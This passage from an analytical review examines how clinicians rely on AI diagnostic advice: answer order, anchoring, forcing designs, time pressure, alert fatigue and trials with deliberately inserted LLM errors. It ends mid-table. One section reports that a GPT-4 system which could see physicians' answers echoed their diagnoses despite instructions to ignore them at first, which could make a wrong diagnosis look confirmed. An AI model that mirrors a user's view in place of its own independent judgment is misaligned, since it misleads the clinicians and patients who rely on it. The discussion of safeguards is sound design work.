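Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared having the physician answer first with having an LLM answer first. They recruited 70 American physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training and nearly all in internal medicine. In the winter of 2024–25, each physician spent an hour online working through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from.

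The system was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. It was meant to analyze the case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's, and criticize each diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned each small online session to one of two orders:

- **AI first (27 physicians).** The physician pasted in the case and saw the AI's five diagnoses and seven next steps before answering.
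- **AI second (43 physicians).** The physician answered with the help of ordinary resources such as PubMed or Google, pasted the case and those answers into the system, and then kept or revised them.

No separate group worked without AI. For the control, the researchers used the first answers of the AI-second group.

| Condition | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% | Not reported |
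| AI second | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | Not reported |

The abstract gives 90 percent for the AI alone, apparently because it uses the median. These percentages are scores for whole answers, so 85 percent doesn't mean that physicians diagnosed 85 percent of cases correctly.

Both groups scored significantly higher with AI than the control. The AI-first group scored 3 points higher than the AI-second group (95 percent confidence interval, −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it does not rule out a smaller one that would still matter to patients. On the part of the score for the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did 8.9 percent better, which was statistically significant.

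Physicians in the AI-second group, who were meant to answer before the AI did, took 57 seconds longer per case, but this difference could be due to chance. Six of them had not followed the procedure, for instance by pasting in the case without their own answers. When these six were excluded, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. The added time is modest for a case that takes more than ten minutes.

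The benefit of a second opinion is harder to judge because the scores of 75 and 82 percent come from the same physicians, before and after they saw the AI's analysis. Some of them might have improved their answers just by looking at the case again. A group that reconsidered without AI would have shown how much a second look helps on its own.

### What happened when the AI was wrong

The trial provides little evidence on this. Everett and colleagues inserted no errors and didn't report separately how physicians responded to right and wrong advice, so readers can't calculate switch or refusal rates from the published results. The nearest evidence comes from the AI-second group. After these physicians saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Eleven of the 12 drops were one point out of four, and the other was two points.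 The AI probably led some physicians away from better answers in those 12 cases, but the paper doesn't report whether the AI's own diagnosis was wrong in them. There is no such count for the AI-first group because those physicians never answered alone.

The researchers describe one error, in which the AI claimed that a patient had a fever when her temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. A physician in the AI-first group noticed and corrected it. Anyone could check that claim against the case, unlike a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

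The results are compatible with people deferring more when they see the AI first. The AI alone scored higher than physicians working without it, so following it closely would tend to raise their scores, and the AI-first group did score closer to the AI. With a less accurate AI, the same deference could have lowered their scores. But the trial didn't measure deference, and the AI-first group may have done better because it received better advice.

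In the AI-second group, the LLM could see the physician's answers before giving its own. The researchers had told it to ignore them at first, but it evidently did not always do so. In the 29 cases they examined from this group, the LLM's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time. In 29 cases from the other group, where the LLM had not seen a physician's answers, its analysis included all three of a matched physician's diagnoses only 3 percent of the time. The LLM could therefore have appeared to confirm a physician's wrong diagnosis by repeating it.

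Software can prevent this by storing the physician's answer and hiding it from the LLM until the LLM has answered. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests a similar but untested safeguard, which is to record both preliminary judgments before sharing either. If the LLM sees the clinician's answer before giving its own, making the clinician answer first can protect her judgment but compromise the system's.

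### Anchoring on the system's answer

A clinician can anchor on whichever answer comes first, the system's or her own. She may then look harder for evidence that supports it than for evidence against it.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested how a system's answer influences radiologists. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The system estimated the likelihood of each finding and showed a red flag if the estimate reached 60 percent. Eleven radiologists saw the flags and estimates from the start, and eight answered before seeing them.

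A finding with an estimate of 61 percent is hardly more likely to be real than one with 59 percent, so if radiologists report the first much more often, the flag is probably influencing them. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 48 percent of findings just above the threshold and 20 percent of those just below it, a gap of 28 points. Among those who answered first, the figures were 40 and 25 percent, a gap of 15 points. This second group rarely changed their answers after seeing the flags, so most of their gap must reflect differences between the findings. The 13-point difference between the two gaps is therefore a better estimate of the flag's influence than the full 28 points.

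The flags had less influence on whether radiologists reported critical findings, meaning those that needed immediate care. Radiologists who saw the flags before answering reported 67 percent of flagged critical findings, against 65 percent among those who answered first. For other flagged findings, the figures were 76 and 65 percent. The researchers suggest that radiologists put more effort into the critical ones. They made this comparison only after seeing the results, so it needs confirming.

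The extra agreement helped when the system was right and hurt when it was wrong. On findings where experts usually agree with one another, radiologists who saw the flags first were right 96 percent of the time when the system was right, compared with 94 percent for those who answered first. When the system was wrong, the figures were 62 and 66 percent. These differences are uncertain because there were so few radiologists, but they are in the expected direction. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91 and 90 percent.

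### Defending one's own answer

The radiologists who answered first, by contrast, changed only 5 percent of their answers that conflicted with the system's, even though the system was right more often than they were. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the system. According to earlier psychological research cited by Fogliato and colleagues, people find it hard to reverse a decision because they have already put effort into it and prefer evidence that supports it. They may also regret a bad outcome more if they reversed their decision than if they kept it, even when reversing gives better results on average.

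This stubbornness can waste most of a good system's value. The radiologist with 1,000 scans would get 900 right by herself. If she sees the system's answer first and follows it in 80 percent of disagreements, whether or not it is right, she gets 916 right. If she answers first and changes her mind in only 10 percent of disagreements, she gets 902 right, because she keeps 45 of the 50 right answers that the system would have contradicted but corrects only 7 of the 70 errors that it could have helped her fix.

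Status may make a doctor more reluctant to change her mind. *The Devil's Advocate* describes an experiment in which 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians diagnosed swallowing disorders from video, with both orders tested. Answering before seeing the AI's answer improved their performance on cases of medium difficulty but could worsen it on difficult ones. The researchers attribute this to a threat to professional identity, since a system that contradicts a recorded answer openly challenges the expert's authority. Seeing the AI's answer first reduced this resistance but risked automation bias in simpler cases. The result counts against a rule that clinicians should always answer first, because they most need good advice on difficult cases.

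Clinicians who commit to an answer do not always defend it. In the experiment in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians who saw the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, followed by those who saw it from the start and then those without AI. Those who diagnosed first were also better at telling right advice from wrong and gained more from good advice that contradicted them. They studied the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. The researchers asked participants to think aloud, which may have made them more careful than they would be in a busy clinic.

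In Everett's experiment, 14 physicians in the AI-second group never asked the LLM a follow-up question, but all 14 changed something in their answers. Adding a next step to a long written answer is easier than abandoning a diagnosis, which may partly explain the contrast with the veterinary radiologists. The radiologists also saw only flags and percentages, while the physicians got a critique of their own reasoning. Specific objections may make people more willing to reconsider, though neither experiment tested this.

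### Designs that make people think before they see advice

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts quick acceptance of a recommendation. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, is the best-known early experiment with AI advice. It compared three forcing designs with two ordinary displays of explanations and with no AI. One forcing design required people to answer before seeing the advice, one showed the advice only on request, and one made people wait for it. Among 199 participants, the forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with explanations alone, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it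 most.

The benefit also depended on need for cognition, a person's willingness to do demanding thinking that nobody requires. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people with more of this trait gained more from cognitive forcing, so those least inclined to check advice got the least help. Other early results were weaker. Fogliato and colleagues cite one experiment in which answering first improved predictions only marginally, and another of their own that found no difference between the orders. The participants in these early studies were lay people, who have neither a clinician's knowledge nor a professional reputation to defend.

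Recent tests on clinical decisions are few, and their results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

A more encouraging result comes from Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026). They had 96 physicians in China diagnose 10 written cases, then showed them advice from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses matched, the physician went on to the next case. If they differed, she could revise hers. The researchers varied what they told physicians about responsibility:

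| Responsibility message | Final diagnoses that were right |
|---|---|
| None (control) | 59.2% |
| The physician bears full responsibility | 59.6% |
| Physician and AI developers share it equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility tied to disagreements | 71.7% |

The gain from the reminders was statistically significant, while the drop with equal responsibility could be due to chance. Telling physicians they were fully responsible made almost no difference. Physicians who got the reminders also reported a lighter mental load and better collaboration, so people don't necessarily dislike a forcing design.

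The experiment was small, with only 24 physicians in each group, and Liu and Wu didn't report results separately for right and wrong advice. Physicians with the reminders revised their answers more often than the control group, so their improvement may have come from accepting more good advice, without rejecting more bad advice. The other responsibility groups also saw prompts before their final answers, so timing alone may not explain the difference. Because every physician answered before seeing the system's advice, the experiment shows how a hospital might improve that procedure, but not whether to adopt it.

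Users' opinions of answering first vary as much as its effects. The veterinary radiologists who answered first found the AI less useful than their colleagues did. In Everett's trial, 95 percent of the physicians who answered first and 96 percent of those who saw the AI's answer first said they would use the tool in their daily work. These physicians had volunteered for a study of AI, and the tool gave them a lot of information. Whether users like answering first may therefore depend less on the order than on whether the advice seems worth waiting for.

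### A scheduled scan and an emergency

For scheduled image reading, the radiologist should usually answer first, and the system should alert her when it disagrees in either direction. This preserves an independent reading and adds little time. The veterinary radiologists took about 190 seconds per image whether they answered before or after the system. But a radiologist who has committed to an answer judges challenges to it poorly, so unresolved disagreements should go to a colleague who has not yet read the scan.

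Breast-screening programs that use two readers already resolve disagreements through arbitration, which takes staff time. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a trial in which replacing the second radiologist with AI halved the number of independent human readings and preserved cancer detection, but increased arbitration by 38 percent. Arbitration also can't correct errors that nobody disputes. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* therefore recommends choosing AI whose strengths complement those of the human readers, as well as testing its accuracy on its own. If a department has no colleague to spare and its system is clearly more accurate than its radiologists, showing them the system's output first may produce better results overall. The department should first test how many of the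 system's errors the radiologists would accept when they see its output first.

In an emergency, the choice depends on whether a clinician is already assessing the patient. If she is, she can state a working diagnosis in a few seconds before opening the system's output, and she shouldn't delay urgent treatment to fill in a form. None of these experiments took place in an emergency, where time pressure may change how people respond to either order.

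An alert about a patient nobody has assessed has to come first, because its purpose is to bring a clinician to the bedside. The hospital can still limit the alert to prompting an immediate examination and a quick check for reasons to avoid the standard treatment, and leave the treatment order to the clinician who does both. In Adam Hart's case, the order for fluids came before the examination.

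## Allowing for time pressure, workload and emotional strain

Adam Hart could object to the order for fluids because he had examined the patient before anyone started the fluids. On a busier night he might not have had the chance. A clinician may have too little time for the case in front of her, or enough time for any one case but too many cases or alerts to check them all. She may also have the time but overlook the catheter because fear, distress or exhaustion has narrowed her attention. A hospital needs to know which problem it has, because the remedies differ. Five extra minutes per patient won't help a nurse much if she gets 100 alerts a shift. Reducing alerts won't do much for a paramedic whose patient has stopped breathing.

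Time pressure, workload and emotional strain could each make a clinician accept too many of a system's recommendations or reject too many. If she is short of time, she may accept a recommendation because agreeing is quicker than looking for evidence, or ignore it because reading it takes longer than deciding alone. A long queue of cases may lead her to approve the system's answers in bulk, while a long list of unimportant alerts may lead her to dismiss the next one unread. Under stress, she may accept a definite answer too readily, or keep to her plan and fail to take in a warning.

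Earlier research doesn't settle whether time pressure makes people depend more or less on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments from several fields. In one, people depended more on automation when time was short, and in another they depended on it less. Time pressure strengthened anchoring when people used AI to predict students' performance, but had no significant effect on it when consumers judged prices.

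### Ten seconds to judge an image

Rosbach and colleagues ran an experiment with 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. The participants looked at images of stained tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumor cells. Pathologists usually do this by eye, since counting takes too long, and their estimates often differ widely. The estimate matters because genetic tests need enough tumor DNA to work. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample that has too few tumor cells, the laboratory may run the test and wrongly report that there is no mutation.

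Each participant judged 20 images alone, then judged the same 20 two weeks later with a real AI system's estimate on the screen. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown. The display looked more urgent as the seconds passed, and the program limited what participants could do once the time ran out.

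| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the AI's estimate | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right first answer given up for the AI's wrong one | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The reliance figures come from a variant of the weight of advice, the share of the distance toward the advice that a person moves:

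reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Reliance was slightly higher with the countdown (0.54) than without it (0.48), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). If a pathologist's first estimate was 20 percent and the AI's was 40, she would end at 29.6 percent without the countdown and 30.8 percent with it. The published test result implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.11 for the difference in reliance, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice as large as the one measured. Experience seems to have mattered more. In the study's statistical model, people with more than 15 years in the field had a reliance about 0.18 lower than people with less than five, although only two participants were in the least experienced group.

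Some of the increase may not be reliance, because the formula doesn't account for the direction of a change. If the pathologist moves from 20 percent to 10, away from the AI's 40, she scores 0.25, the same as if she had moved toward it and stopped at 25. Chance variation between rounds can also look like reliance, as it could with the sonographers, and hurried estimates probably vary more. A second analysis that accounts for direction gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the participant's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This supports the researchers' conclusion that hurry increases reliance, but noisier first estimates could also explain part of this shift, since they are less accurate predictors of what the person would say the next time.

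Relying more on the AI under time pressure can be reasonable. The countdown seems to have made participants less accurate when they worked alone, but it couldn't affect the AI's estimates. A pathologist who knows she is less accurate when she hurries has good reason to give the AI's estimates more weight, as long as she still notices when they are wrong.

Rosbach and colleagues counted such cases using a cutoff of 25 percent tumor cells, which one common genetic test requires. An answer was right if it fell on the same side of the cutoff as the true value. In 38 of 560 judgments made with AI, or 7 percent, the AI was wrong and a participant who had been right alone was wrong too. This happened equally often with and without the countdown, but with so few cases, the experiment can't rule out that time pressure raises the rate by about four percentage points. The 7 percent also understates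 how persuasive a wrong estimate was, because the researchers divided by all 560 judgments, including those in which the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong.

Participants moved from the wrong side of the cutoff to the right side with the AI only 29 times. The AI led them the wrong way more often, even though it brought their estimates closer to the truth on average. A department that monitored only the average error would see an improvement and might miss the patients whose samples ended up on the wrong side.

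When participants gave up a right answer during the countdown, their final estimates were further from the truth than when they did so without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. But there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The participants were volunteers from a professional network, and most had more than 15 years' experience, so trainees might respond differently. They saw no patient history and no other views of the tissue. The round with AI always came second, so practice may account for some of the gain in accuracy. Rosbach and colleagues also acknowledge that pathologists don't normally work against a countdown on each image. They have a stack of samples to finish by the end of the day and can spend one minute on an easy sample and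 ten on a hard one, but the countdown kept participants from dividing their time this way.

It may also matter whether a clinician is short of time before or after she sees the advice. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier studies in which people relied more on AI when they had little time to study the problem before seeing its advice. Having enough time afterward helped them evaluate the advice and made them less likely to follow it blindly. If this is true of clinicians, a hospital that shows the output sooner to save time could lose some of their independent judgment.

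### An assistant that listens to the consultation

The pathology experiment can't show how many of the 38 lost answers the AI caused, because someone who estimates 24 percent one day might well say 27 two weeks later without any advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to estimate how often doctors and an AI system independently make the same mistake.

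Thirteen family doctors in the Madrid region each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by an LLM. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant transcribed the conversation and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses, with questions to ask and examinations to consider. It gave its suggestions only as text, so the doctor had to read them while listening to the patient and deciding what to ask next. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background and the doctor didn't see its output.

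The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, and the doctors could not look anything up. The doctors could give up to three answers, and these included the right diagnosis in 75 percent of consultations with the assistant and 65 percent without it, a statistically significant difference.

When doctors could see the assistant's main suggestion and it was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent). When the assistant ran in the background and its hidden suggestion was wrong, doctors still gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40 percent), because the cases were hard enough to mislead both. Only the 17-point difference could therefore be a sign of overreliance, and it was not statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the confidence interval ran from 3 points fewer matches to 37 points more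 when doctors could see the suggestion.

In the published counts, doctors' first diagnoses matched 82 percent of the right suggestions they could see and 64 percent of those they couldn't. Showing a suggestion raised agreement by about 18 percentage points when it was right and by about 16 when it was wrong. These are raw figures from a small study, but nothing in them suggests that the doctors could tell right suggestions from wrong ones. The doctors seem to have benefited because the assistant was right more often than wrong.

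The doctors had to run a consultation and judge a list of diagnoses at the same time. The experiment can't show whether this divided attention was to blame, because no group saw the same suggestions after the patient had finished talking. The doctors worked at home in quiet rooms, with nobody waiting outside. The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, but the people who judged whether diagnoses were right did not know when doctors had seen its suggestions.

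The assistant also lengthened the average consultation from 329 seconds to 364. The extra 35 seconds may be well worth it for a difficult diagnosis, but over 20 patients they add up to nearly 12 minutes. Unless the clinic changes its schedule, the last patients of the day may get shorter consultations.

Cusacovich and colleagues measured workload by counting how many consultations each doctor had completed in the previous two hours. The assistant appeared to improve accuracy less after a busy stretch, but this could be due to chance (P = .08). If the pattern is real, busy doctors may have ignored more good suggestions or followed more bad ones. The analysis can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured accuracy rather than reliance.

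### Too many alerts

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention caused by too many irrelevant alerts. *Addressing Alert Fatigue to Improve CDSS Acceptance* describes how doctors who face a stream of pop-up warnings start to overlook important ones. Suppose a nurse gets 50 alerts in a shift and only two of them matter. If she closes all 50 unread, she saves time and is right 48 times, so the habit can seem reasonable until a patient whose alert she missed deteriorates.

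This is underreliance, but the same nurse may rely on the system too much when it shows no alert, as the students in Lyell and colleagues' study did when the software failed to flag an unsafe drug. Someone who has learned to close pop-ups without reading them may still assume that a prescription is safe when none appears. A hospital that counts only dismissed alerts would miss this overreliance.

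Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts, move less urgent ones to a part of the screen where they don't interrupt, or ask doctors for a brief reason when they override one. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) cites reports that asking for a reason reduced inappropriate prescribing, and that less intrusive displays lowered the burden of alerts while improving results. But typing a reason takes time, and staff who are asked for one 50 times a shift will probably start pasting in a stock phrase that the software accepts.

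Cenacchi and colleagues simulated clinicians with computer programs that accepted or rejected an AI system's mental health assessments according to rules the researchers had written. They report that adding a confirmation step raised acceptance by 23 percentage points. Such a simulation can help a developer test software before a trial, but it is not evidence of what an overworked psychologist would do.

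### Whether overloaded doctors reject advice

Cenacchi and colleagues state that physicians under cognitive load are more likely to reject an algorithm's advice to preserve their autonomy. They cite *Save Face or Save Life* (2022), in which Liang and Xue surveyed 182 physicians in a large Chinese hospital over time and interviewed some of them.

Liang and Xue report that physicians who found the hospital's decision support useful resisted its recommendations less, while those who felt that following it would make them lose face resisted more. High time pressure strengthened both effects, so a hurried doctor would be more willing to follow a system they value and less willing to follow one they find humiliating. Whether doctors as a whole reject more advice when they are busy depends on how many feel each way and how strongly.

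The survey also measured time pressure, which is only one source of cognitive load. Resistance is not the same as underreliance, because a physician who resists a wrong recommendation is right to do so. Face may matter more or less in other countries and hospitals, though the rehabilitation physicians may have felt a similar threat when the AI contradicted them.

The pathologists moved slightly further toward the AI's advice when they had to hurry, so they offer little support for the claim that overload makes clinicians reject advice. Alert fatigue supports it better, but clinicians with alert fatigue have usually learned that most alerts are irrelevant. They might respond quite differently to a system that interrupted them twice a day and was nearly always right.

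If time pressure strengthens whatever inclination a doctor already has, a department's average could hide the effect. Suppose half of the doctors follow 10 percent more of the system's recommendations on busy days and the other half follow 10 percent fewer. If both halves normally follow about the same number, the average barely changes, even though both groups may be making more mistakes. A safety lead who wants to know how pressure affects reliance should therefore compare each clinician's busy and quiet shifts.

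### Stress and tunnel vision

Time pressure and stress often occur together, but a clinician can experience either without the other. Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 people in the United States who treat patients before they reach a hospital, including nine paramedics. One said that in a high-pressure situation, "you get tunnel vision". A paramedic concentrating on the most urgent intervention may not learn about a relevant illness that a relaxed conversation would have revealed. Several interviewees said that people in a crisis fall back on their training rather than rise to the occasion.

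An experiment by LeBlanc and colleagues (2012), which Hou and colleagues describe, fits these accounts. Paramedics treated a simulated cardiac patient under high stress. They still carried out the steps they had rehearsed from a checklist, but their overall performance and communication got worse, and they remembered less about the case.

Those results suggest how stress could weaken a check on an AI recommendation. To question the alert, Hart had to notice a catheter, connect it with his patient's kidneys and explain the problem to the charge nurse. Stress tends to impair noticing, remembering and communicating. Staff may be more likely to make the check under stress if they have rehearsed it, for example by looking for reasons to withhold fluids every time they respond to a sepsis alert. Nobody in LeBlanc's experiment used AI, so this remains to be tested.

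It is also unclear whether stress would lead clinicians to follow advice more or less often. Hou and colleagues cite research in which stress led people to reject correct solutions, delay decisions or depend too much on mental shortcuts. Its effect may depend on how a person sees the situation. Someone who feels able to meet the demands may concentrate better, while someone who feels overwhelmed tends to have trouble holding information in mind. Rosbach and colleagues cite research by Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, which found that anxiety makes people seek and use advice. That would make overreliance more likely if anxious clinicians treat a computer's advice like a person's.

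The link between clinicians' stress and their reliance on AI is mostly an inference. LeBlanc's team studied stress without AI, Rosbach and colleagues studied reliance on AI under time pressure without measuring stress, and Hou and colleagues collected opinions about largely hypothetical AI tools. To test the link directly, researchers could have emergency staff treat the same simulated patient with an AI system that makes deliberate errors. A randomly chosen half would work in a calm room, and the other half with alarms sounding and an actor playing a distraught relative. Both groups would need the same amount of time, so that the effect of stress could be separated from that of hurry. The researchers could then compare the two groups' switch and refusal rates.

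The interviews identified practical problems that a designer could overlook. Fifteen of the 25 people interviewed worried that AI would add to their mental load or distract them, and four said that using it could take too long, especially if they had to check its answers elsewhere. They already need their eyes and hands for nearly all their equipment. They would have to look away from the patient to read another screen, and spoken advice would compete with the radio.

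Stress and confusion can also make the recommendation itself less reliable, because someone has to supply the system with information. Ten interviewees said that inaccurate or mistyped data could cause errors later, and one paramedic gave the example of leaving out a vital sign. Another described being sent to patients with abdominal pain and finding them in full cardiac arrest. A system working from the dispatcher's notes would have started with the wrong problem. In an emergency, the quickest useful check may therefore be whether the system has the basic facts right.

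Hou and colleagues propose that AI should adapt to the severity of the emergency. During a cardiac arrest, it would record data without interrupting. In less urgent cases it would offer help on request, and it would make unprompted suggestions only when the situation was calm. Holding back makes sense for advice that a clinician has to weigh, such as a list of possible diagnoses, but it would be dangerous to withhold a warning that she is about to give ten times the right dose of a drug. The interviewees wanted a tool that could double-check drugs and doses when they were tired, but the researchers had asked them to imagine an AI that was always accurate. With a real one, they would also have to decide in the middle of an emergency whether a warning was a mistake.

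### Sixty minutes for 40 recommendations

A hospital can't remove every source of pressure, but it can work out how much checking its staff have time for. Suppose a clinician receives 40 AI recommendations in a shift, four of which are wrong. A proper check takes four minutes and she has 60 minutes for checking, so she can check 15. If she chooses them at random and makes no mistakes in her checks, she will catch an average of 1.5 errors (15 × 4 ÷ 40), and the other 2.5 will get through. In about one shift in seven, she will catch none.

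She can do better by choosing which recommendations to check. Suppose 10 of the 40 are high-stakes, such as the dose of a blood thinner, and one of these is wrong. The other three errors are among the 30 routine recommendations. If she checks all 10 high-stakes recommendations and five random routine ones, she still catches 1.5 errors on average, always including the dangerous one. If she chose all 15 at random, she would catch the dangerous one in only about 15 of every 40 shifts.

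She can instead check the 15 recommendations that seem most doubtful, perhaps because they conflict with her own assessment or a laboratory value is missing. Suppose these 15 include three of the four errors, and the dangerous error is as likely as the others to be included. She then catches three errors but misses the dangerous one in a quarter of her shifts. She can also combine the two methods by checking all 10 high-stakes recommendations and five doubtful routine ones. If one in five doubtful recommendations is wrong, she catches two errors, including the dangerous one.

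The last column of the table assumes that the dangerous error does 10 units of harm and the other three do one each, so all four together would do 13.

| How she chooses 15 checks | Errors caught | Chance of catching the dangerous error | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.5 | 38% | 4.9 |
| High stakes, then random | 1.5 | 100% | 10.5 |
| Most doubtful | 3 | 75% | 9.8 |
| High stakes, then doubtful | 2 | 100% | 11 |

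Choosing what to check based on doubt alone catches the most errors, but considering both doubt and stakes prevents more harm if the dangerous error is more than five times as harmful as each of the others. Stakes should therefore get more weight on a ward where a few mistakes could be fatal than on one where most mistakes have similar consequences.

Checking the most doubtful recommendations works only if wrong ones tend to look doubtful, and some don't. In the Madrid simulation, doctors often made the same mistakes as the assistant even without seeing its suggestions, and a mistake the doctor shares doesn't look doubtful to them. If only one of the four errors is among her 15 most doubtful recommendations, she catches one, which is fewer than she would catch on average by choosing at random. Using two or three of the 15 checks on randomly picked recommendations is sensible because these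 can reveal errors nobody suspected.

She might instead try two-minute checks, which could cover 30 recommendations containing three errors on average. But if hurrying means that she recognizes only half of the errors she looks at, she catches 1.5 on average, the same as if she had checked 15 recommendations properly. If she recognizes fewer than half, she catches fewer errors than she would have with the slower checks. She may also start to reject correct recommendations by mistake, and she now has 27 of them to judge on average instead of 13 or 14.

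The hospital can also reduce the number of recommendations. Suppose it switches off 20 routine ones that rarely affect treatment, and one of the four errors was among them. The clinician can then check 15 of the remaining 20 and will catch an average of 2.25 of the three remaining errors, even if she chooses at random. Fewer than one error per shift gets through on average, compared with 2.5 before. The hospital also loses 19 correct recommendations, so it should first find out whether anyone was using them.

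A clinician would need 160 minutes to check all 40 recommendations properly. If the hospital's policy requires her to check them all in the 60 minutes she has, she can spend only 90 seconds on each. She will then have to skip most of each check or sign for checks she hasn't made, and the hospital's records will show that a clinician reviewed all 40.

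## Training clinicians and flagging doubtful recommendations

A clinician who can check only 15 of 40 recommendations needs to know which ones to doubt. A hospital can train her to recognize them or use software that marks them. The EU's AI Act will require training for staff who oversee high-risk systems, but trained physicians still do worse when some of the advice they see is wrong.

### Trained physicians and inserted errors

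*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to see the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Three other physicians, who didn't know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

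In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, Azra Bihorac (2026), a physician who teaches AI in medicine, describes one of the errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease. It cited an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles, that appeared nowhere in the information given to the physicians. A physician could have caught this error by looking for the test in the case, without knowing how an LLM works.

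| | Sound advice on all six | Errors in three of six | Raw loss | Loss on the three flawed vignettes, if all of it fell there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 23.2 points |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 28.8 points |

After statistical adjustment, the loss was 14.0 points for the reasoning score (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7) and 18.3 points for the first-choice diagnosis (10.0 to 26.6).

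The last column of the table is an estimate. Both groups received sound advice on three vignettes. If they scored equally well on those, the second group must have averaged 61.7 percent on the flawed ones, because the average of 84.9 and 61.7 is 73.3. But physicians who noticed an error may have begun to distrust sound advice too. That would have lowered the second group's scores on the sound vignettes, and its average on the flawed ones would be above 61.7 percent. Or they may have become more careful with every case and done better on the sound vignettes, which would put the average on the flawed ones below 61.7 percent.

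Some physicians may never have seen the wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those who consulted it, their loss on flawed vignettes would be about 33 points (23.2 ÷ 0.7).

But the wrong advice doesn't account for all of this drop, because the comparison group had good advice rather than none. Suppose physicians working alone would have scored 75 percent on the three vignettes. Then the errors lowered the second group's score by about 13 points, and the other 10 points came from help that only the first group received. Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias, but without a group that worked alone, they can't tell how much of it automation bias caused. By the same estimate as before, the physicians given wrong advice still put the right diagnosis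 first in about 62 percent of the flawed vignettes.

### Whether the training helped

Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the results can't show what effect it had. The course prevented a third of the loss if untrained physicians would have lost 35 points on the flawed vignettes, but it did nothing if they would have lost 23. As Bihorac points out, the trial doesn't support the claim in Ashoo's *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026) that AI training made no difference to automation bias. It supports the narrower conclusion that a hospital can't assume its staff will catch errors because they have taken a course.

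Another trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation because all 60 participants had AI training. Nobody seems to have published a trial that would settle the matter by randomly assigning clinicians to a course or no course and counting the wrong recommendations each group rejects.

The closest thing is an experiment on learning to diagnose, which Bihorac describes. Researchers in China randomly assigned 496 fourth-year medical students to different kinds of practice. One AI tool gave answers on request. Another asked students to explain their reasoning and gave no answers. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, they gave the students one difficult case:

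| Practice | Right diagnosis a week later |
|---|---|
| Started with questions about their reasoning only | 24.6% |
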